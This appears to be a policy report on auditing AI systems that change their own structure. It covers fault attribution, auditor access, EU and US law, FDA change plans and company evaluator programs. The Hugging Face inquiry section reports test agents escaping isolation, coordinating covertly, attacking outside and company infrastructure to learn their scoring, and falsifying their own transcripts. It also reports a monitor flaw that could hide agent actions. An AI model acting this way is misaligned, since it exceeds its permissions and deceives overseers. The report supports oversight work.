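Even with a full trace, someone has to work out where things went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied how hard this is, using 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts looked for the decisive error in each failure, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

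The researchers then gave the same job to language models. The best results were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and only 14.2% for finding the exact step.

The logs in that study left out much of what the agents had read. Chen and colleagues collected 220 new failures with full traces, including each module's inputs and the system's design. They also let some of the investigating models rerun the system from a chosen step.

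| What the investigating model could use | Right module | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of each module | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and a system it could rerun | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The investigating models in these tests also had the correct answer to the original task. Without it, the best method's accuracy fell to 60.6% for finding the module and 27.6% for finding the step. A regulator that invents applicants knows the correct answers for them, but it may not know the correct answer for a real claim. Early mistakes can be especially hard to find. In one of the three systems, the models found the right step in 52% of failures that began in the last third of the trace, but in only 8% of those that began in the first third.

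Newer commercial models did better on the 2025 data, according to results Zheng and colleagues reported in October 2026. On long transcripts, which averaged 29 steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82.1% of the time and the right step 35.7% of the time. No model found the right step in more than 39.3% of the long transcripts. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 28 of these, so a single transcript would move a score by 3.6 points. *DCFA* (2026) and *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) each propose a new method and also describe long traces as still difficult.

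Experts don't always agree on which module to blame. In the case of the household earning £600 a week, Zhang and colleagues' definition would make the small model responsible, because its weekly figure was the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues hold a later module responsible if it was supposed to catch the mistake and failed. Under their definition, the checkers would be responsible if they were supposed to verify the pay period. The regulator might order a different repair depending on which definition it adopted.

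At these levels of accuracy, a regulator can use a model's answer as a lead but not as a finding. It could confirm the lead on a replica by correcting the suspected module's output and rerunning the claim. If the assistant then rejects the household's claim, the error was decisive. Correcting the checkers instead would also lead to a rejection, so the regulator would still have to decide which module should have done the conversion.

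### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and some had been given impossible tasks by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents then behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

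About 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The agents changed the system's structure by creating connections that their operator had not intended.

An overseer who read only the agents' submitted answers would have seen separate attempts at separate tasks. The evidence of coordination came from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. One agent had sent hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it.

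The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts examined contained small falsehoods. A supplier should therefore store traces where the modules being traced can't edit them.

The investigators also had far too much material to read. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught any lies. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk described the AI analysis as "very credulous" because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

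OpenAI let the investigators study the logs only in its offices, where they spent six days over three visits, and it could remove non-public information from what they published. Cotra said it took them until the last day to learn how the agents had organised themselves. The inquiry did not cover the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought was probably more important than the part the investigators were allowed to study.

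According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to go further and establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. METR acknowledges that such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

### What access costs

Suppliers have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who stole a model's weights would have a valuable trade secret and could misuse the model. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks.

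The technical safeguard is a remote interface that lets auditors run tests on a model's internals without copying the weights. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and send them to the developer to run on the real one. Deciding which results are safe to release is hard, because a small part of the weights may be harmless, while some calculations based on the weights could allow an auditor to reconstruct them.

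Auditors can also work in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities. OpenAI's arrangement with METR was similar, but time was short. The Indian Express quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, who points out that nuclear and aviation companies also care about their intellectual property. She argues that if they can give outsiders access to their systems, AI companies can too.

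The legal safeguards come from financial auditing and include confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

These measures protect the supplier, but traces can also expose the people whose claims they contain. A trace from the claims assistant may include payslips and details of an applicant's children. The regulator can avoid most of this exposure by submitting invented claims and reading only those traces, but it would then miss faults that only real claims trigger. A small random sample of real traces, with names and addresses removed, would be a reasonable compromise, though a person with unusual circumstances might still be recognisable.

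Auditors' time is limited too. If every investigation took 27 minutes, as in the 2025 study, tracing the assistant's 200 wrong decisions a year would take 90 hours. Investigating all 6,000 split votes would take 2,700 hours, more than a year's work for one person. An AI model could do some of the reading, but Vadlamani and colleagues ask who would then audit that model. Using a model can also be expensive. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for its models.

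Auditors who depend on an invitation may also hold back. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure.

### Internal evidence that may disappear

Auditors with full access still need records that people can understand. The Hugging Face inquiry was possible because the agents reasoned and sent messages in text. Taylor and colleagues warn that oversight depends on features of today's AI systems that may not last. They identify more than 20 ways oversight could get worse, drawing on interviews with 25 experts, published research and their own analysis.

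AI systems mostly store memories as text, but future systems might store them as lists of numbers or keep changing their weights while in use. At present, an auditor can read the claims assistant's note that claims with back-payments should go to the large model. If the assistant stored the same instruction as a list of numbers, a complete trace would show that the memory had changed but not what the change meant. If it learned by adjusting its weights after each claim, the auditor would have no separate note to read, and the configuration's hash would change every time.

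Models' written reasoning could also become less informative. Auditors would then have to rely more on observing what a system does or on examining its activations. Observing actions works best when harmful actions are obviously harmful, and methods for examining activations are still immature.

The experts disagreed about some of these forecasts, including whether models that reason without readable text will become the norm. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes that affect oversight, and design their systems to preserve oversight. A regulator could apply this to the claims assistant by requiring the supplier to keep the assistant's memory in readable text, and by requiring a new audit if the supplier switches to any other format.

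## What do current laws and company commitments give auditors?

A regulator can demand traces, fault counts or a readable memory only if a law, a contract or a promise from the supplier entitles it to them. The usefulness of any such arrangement for a system that changes its structure depends on what the regulator may see, which changes require a new assessment, and whether the company must report internal faults.

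### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which companies build into many products. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission has had this power since August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes it as a second step, for cases where the provider's own information is insufficient or the Act's scientific panel has raised an alert. A provider that refuses access faces a fine.

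The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for an API, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, as long as the request suits the purpose of the evaluation. It can also make the provider switch off logging of its access, which makes it harder for the provider to recognise the Commission's queries and give them special treatment.

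On paper, no other arrangement described here gives an overseer stronger rights of access. The power covers models, though, and it is less clear how far it extends to the rest of a composite system. Hosting infrastructure and system state probably include some of the parts around a model, such as a router or a memory. But a company that builds a product from someone else's model may hold those parts itself, and the Commission's request goes to the model's provider.

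*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) analyses how the general-purpose AI code of practice handles changes to models. Providers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must re-evaluate a model when the computing power used to train or run it, or the tools and permissions it has, cross certain thresholds. They must also update their report on the model when its capabilities change materially. The provider itself judges whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety argument, so it can treat each change in a long series of small ones as immaterial. These requirements mostly concern models that become more capable, and a router change that sends more requests to a weaker model might not trigger any of them.

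Signatories must report serious incidents, such as major cybersecurity breaches, at any stage of a model's life, including before release. They don't have to report a fault in one module that another module corrected.

### High-risk systems and "substantial modification"

If the housing agency were in the EU, its claims assistant would count as high-risk, because the Act lists decisions on eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

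The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before the system goes into use. For benefits decisions, the provider does this itself. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

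This definition depends on a change's effects, which the supplier may not know when it makes the change. Suppose the supplier installs the small model that copies weekly wages into a field meant for monthly income. If the resulting errors violate the Act's accuracy requirement, the change was a substantial modification from the start. But the supplier believed the new model was more accurate, so it had no reason to order a new assessment.

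The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The notes in the assistant's memory could qualify. The exception would cover very little if the description were narrow, such as "notes may send claims with back-payments to the large model", but almost anything the memory did if "the assistant improves its routing with experience" were enough. Because the provider assesses its own system, no outsider has to approve the wording beforehand.

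The Act gives authorities fairly good access to records. High-risk systems have to log events automatically, including events that help identify a substantial modification, and authorities can obtain the logs and the technical documentation. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. Providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a wrongful refusal might qualify in some cases, but a split vote or a successful retry would not.

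### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, have many nearly identical provisions. Both apply to companies that develop frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, review it every year, and issue a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model.

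The framework must also explain how the company decides when it has "substantially modified" a model enough to require a disclosure, so each company writes its own definition of a material change. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law provides a way to independently verify what the companies report.

The two laws differ more on incident reporting. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York allows 72 hours. Both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California also protects employees who raise concerns about such risks. That protection matters for masked faults because an employee may be the only person who knows about them.

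In September 2026 California passed two further laws, both about auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 provides for "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to carry out its duties on selecting and regulating them. A California State Senate press release describes the framework as voluntary, so these organisations will depend on developers being willing to give them access.

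Under an early version of SB 813, if a model injured somebody while it was certified, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The official summary of the final version does not mention this presumption. For a composite system, the presumption could have covered a configuration that no certifier had examined, because the certificate would have been tied to the product's name.

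Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. If a system changes materially once a week on average, the configuration each audit examines will last for about one week of the year.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Medical device regulators have gone furthest in approving a product together with its future changes. In the US, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change to a device. But it can describe certain changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024).

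The FDA published draft guidance on these plans in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The current text is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025). *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the final version covers all software functions that use AI, while the draft covered only machine learning.

A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarised:

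- The description of modifications lists the planned changes. They should be few and specific enough to test. The manufacturer also explains whether people or software will make each change, and whether all devices will get it or only those at particular sites.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way users will learn about the update.
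- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from two more makes of scanner. The protocol could require testing the new version on 1,000 scans it has never processed, and allow it into use only if it finds at least 95% of the strokes. If it finds fewer, the manufacturer has to keep the old version.

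The manufacturer can't use the plan to give the device a new purpose. For example, the plan could allow the program to learn to read images from another scanner, but not to look for tumours. Other significant changes outside the plan still need a separate application.

This approach requires the manufacturer and the regulator to agree on which changes matter before anyone makes them. Under SB 53 or the code of practice, the company makes that judgement alone. The manufacturer also has a good reason to disclose the changes it plans, because any it leaves out may require a new application later.

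### Would such a plan work for a system that changes itself?

Under the FDA's guidance, a plan can cover changes that software makes automatically, without a person approving every update, but the manufacturer must know what the updates could be and have a way to test them.

Suppose the regulator authorises a plan that lets the claims assistant's router vary the share of claims it sends to the large model between 5% and 20%. If s is that share, the overall error rate is

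s × (large model's error rate) + (1 − s) × (small model's error rate)

The overall error rate is linear in s, so the worst case is always at one end of the range. If the large model errs on 1% of its claims and the small model never errs, the overall rate can't exceed 0.2%. The regulator can therefore approve the whole range after measuring the two models' error rates, without knowing where in the range the router is on a given day.

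The formula assumes that each model's error rate stays the same as the share changes, which may not be true. A router that sends more claims to the large model will probably send it different kinds of claims, and the large model may do worse on those.

Notes in the memory are harder to cover. Suppose there are ten types of claim and a note can send any type to either model, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements. If the handling of one type never depends on where the others go, the regulator needs to test only 20 combinations of claim type and model. Testing each combination with 300 claims takes 6,000 claims, or 60 days at 100 a day. If the assistant handles them all correctly, the regulator can be 95% confident that the error rate for each combination, taken individually, is below 1%.

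To make this work, the supplier would have to restrict the notes to a fixed form that names a kind of claim and a model. Free text could affect the models in ways nobody had listed, just as SE-Agent's programming notes weakened its refusals of harmful requests. A plan is even less suitable for an agent that rewrites its own code, because such an agent is meant to find changes its developers did not think of.

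The protocol also requires a test before a change takes effect, but the assistant's note affects the next claim of its kind. The supplier could hold new notes back until a batch of test claims has passed overnight. Notes would then take effect a day later, and no claim would go through an untested route.

A supplier's plan also doesn't bind other companies that make changes. If the firm that hosts the large model compresses it to save money, the supplier may not know. The supplier would need a contract with the host to restrict such changes.

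### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the agreement's four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board. The accord is voluntary and does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method.

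The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's text, which requires the external auditor to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The quoted clauses do not specify what access the auditor will get or which changes require a new review. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, which has to make sure that the company fixes any problems. An internal fault could therefore be reported to the board but not to a regulator.

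A separate federal scheme, also voluntary, began in June. Under an executive order, developers can give the government up to a month before release to examine their most advanced systems for national security risks (Newsday, 2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework for these reviews. As with any audit before release, the company may launch a different configuration from the one examined.

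### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. By late November, the two companies had given outsiders quite different terms.

Anthropic gave six people from METR access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that they have company computers, office space and system access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic staff can share information with the METR group as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

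OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor has a defined task. For example, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers.

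| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Contact with staff | Similar to a colleague's | Pre-approved employees, with others on request |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Only agreed claims, models and periods; no internal Slack messages |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto it but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not findings just because they are unfavourable |

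Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism of the assessors' lack of access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging tool, and of the list of approved employees. In the article, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that interviews with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed the projects but concluded that they fall well short of Altman's promise. He also noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

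The restriction on talking to staff makes composite systems especially hard to evaluate. The documents an evaluator thinks to request may leave out a router or a retry rule that the engineer who added it could quickly point out.

In an earlier pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the system that monitors the company's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public.

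The monitoring system was also changing during the pilot. The researchers assessed it as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI later told the researchers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its live safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

Evaluators can also publicly disagree with the companies that host them. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample. METR needed access to the evidence to reach this result, but it did not need to find a dangerous model.

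Independence remains a concern, since the companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. The EU's rules at least require the Commission to consider any contracts an expert had with the provider in the previous 12 months.

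### Systems that never leave the company

Companies keep many of the most capable AI systems for internal use, to write code or help with research. Kwon and Casper call this internal deployment. These systems have no outside customers to complain about them, and outside researchers can't query them, so a regulator lacks even black-box access. They often have fewer safeguards than public products and more permissions, such as starting training runs or calling on other AI systems.

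The AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think commercial AI development should not qualify for the exemption, but the exemption's limits are untested. For a model used only internally, European regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes. The code of practice requires a detailed report only when the model goes on the market.

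Laws in California and New York require companies to provide quarterly summaries of the risks from using frontier models internally. The summaries don't have to include the underlying test data. Both laws also require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" internally, but neither defines "extensively".

Internal systems can also change faster, because no customer needs a stable version. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, even though no single change met the company's own threshold for disclosure.

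A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request a system's code, training data and weights, but the department would first have to know that the system existed. New York requires large developers to register with the state, which identifies the companies but not their internal systems.

California's dispute with OpenAI shows how hard it can be to get information even after an incident is public. In July, agents in an internal OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face. In November, the state sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating California's unfair competition law. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state counts at least 80 incidents and complains that its subpoenas produced little beyond public information and redacted messages. OpenAI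 says it has investigated openly and engaged constructively with the state. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Voluntary reviews have filled part of the gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered one month and assessed the risks from agents working inside the companies.

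### The claims assistant after its router changes

Suppose the claims assistant's router used to send 10% of claims to the large model and now sends 50%. If the large model still gets 1% of its claims wrong and the small model gets none wrong, wrong decisions rise from 200 a year to 1,000.

| Arrangement | What may the overseer see? | Does the change require a new assessment? | Must the supplier report faults that the assistant corrected? |
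|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Documents and logs; source code as a last resort | Yes, if it was unplanned and breaks the accuracy requirement | No |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The model, through its provider | Probably not, because neither model changed | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Nothing, unless the supplier develops frontier models | No | No |
| White House accord | Nothing, because the supplier has not signed it | No | No |
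| A plan modelled on the FDA's | Whatever the plan specifies | Yes, if 50% is outside the approved range | Only if the plan requires it |

Under the high-risk rules, whether the assistant needs a new assessment can depend on what caused the change. If the supplier made an unplanned adjustment to the router, it may have to assess the assistant again. If the assistant's own notes caused the same shift, and the technical documentation had described how they would do so, the change falls under the exception for systems that learn. Applicants receive the same 800 extra wrong decisions in both cases. A plan that sets a fixed range for the router's behaviour avoids this difference, because the limit applies whatever the cause.

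The agency may be able to get more from a contract than the regulator can from these laws. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems* lists terms a company should demand before it relies on another firm's model. They include advance notice of changes, a test and sign-off before a change reaches customers, a way to roll it back, and access to logs. The company should also be able to reproduce failures without relying only on the supplier's explanation. Within one business day of a significant change or incident, its managers should be able to establish what changed, who was affected, and which controls worked.

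For the claims assistant, the agency could require the supplier to report the router's shares and the number of retries each week, and to give the regulator the same figures. It would have to negotiate these terms before signing, while the supplier still wanted the contract.
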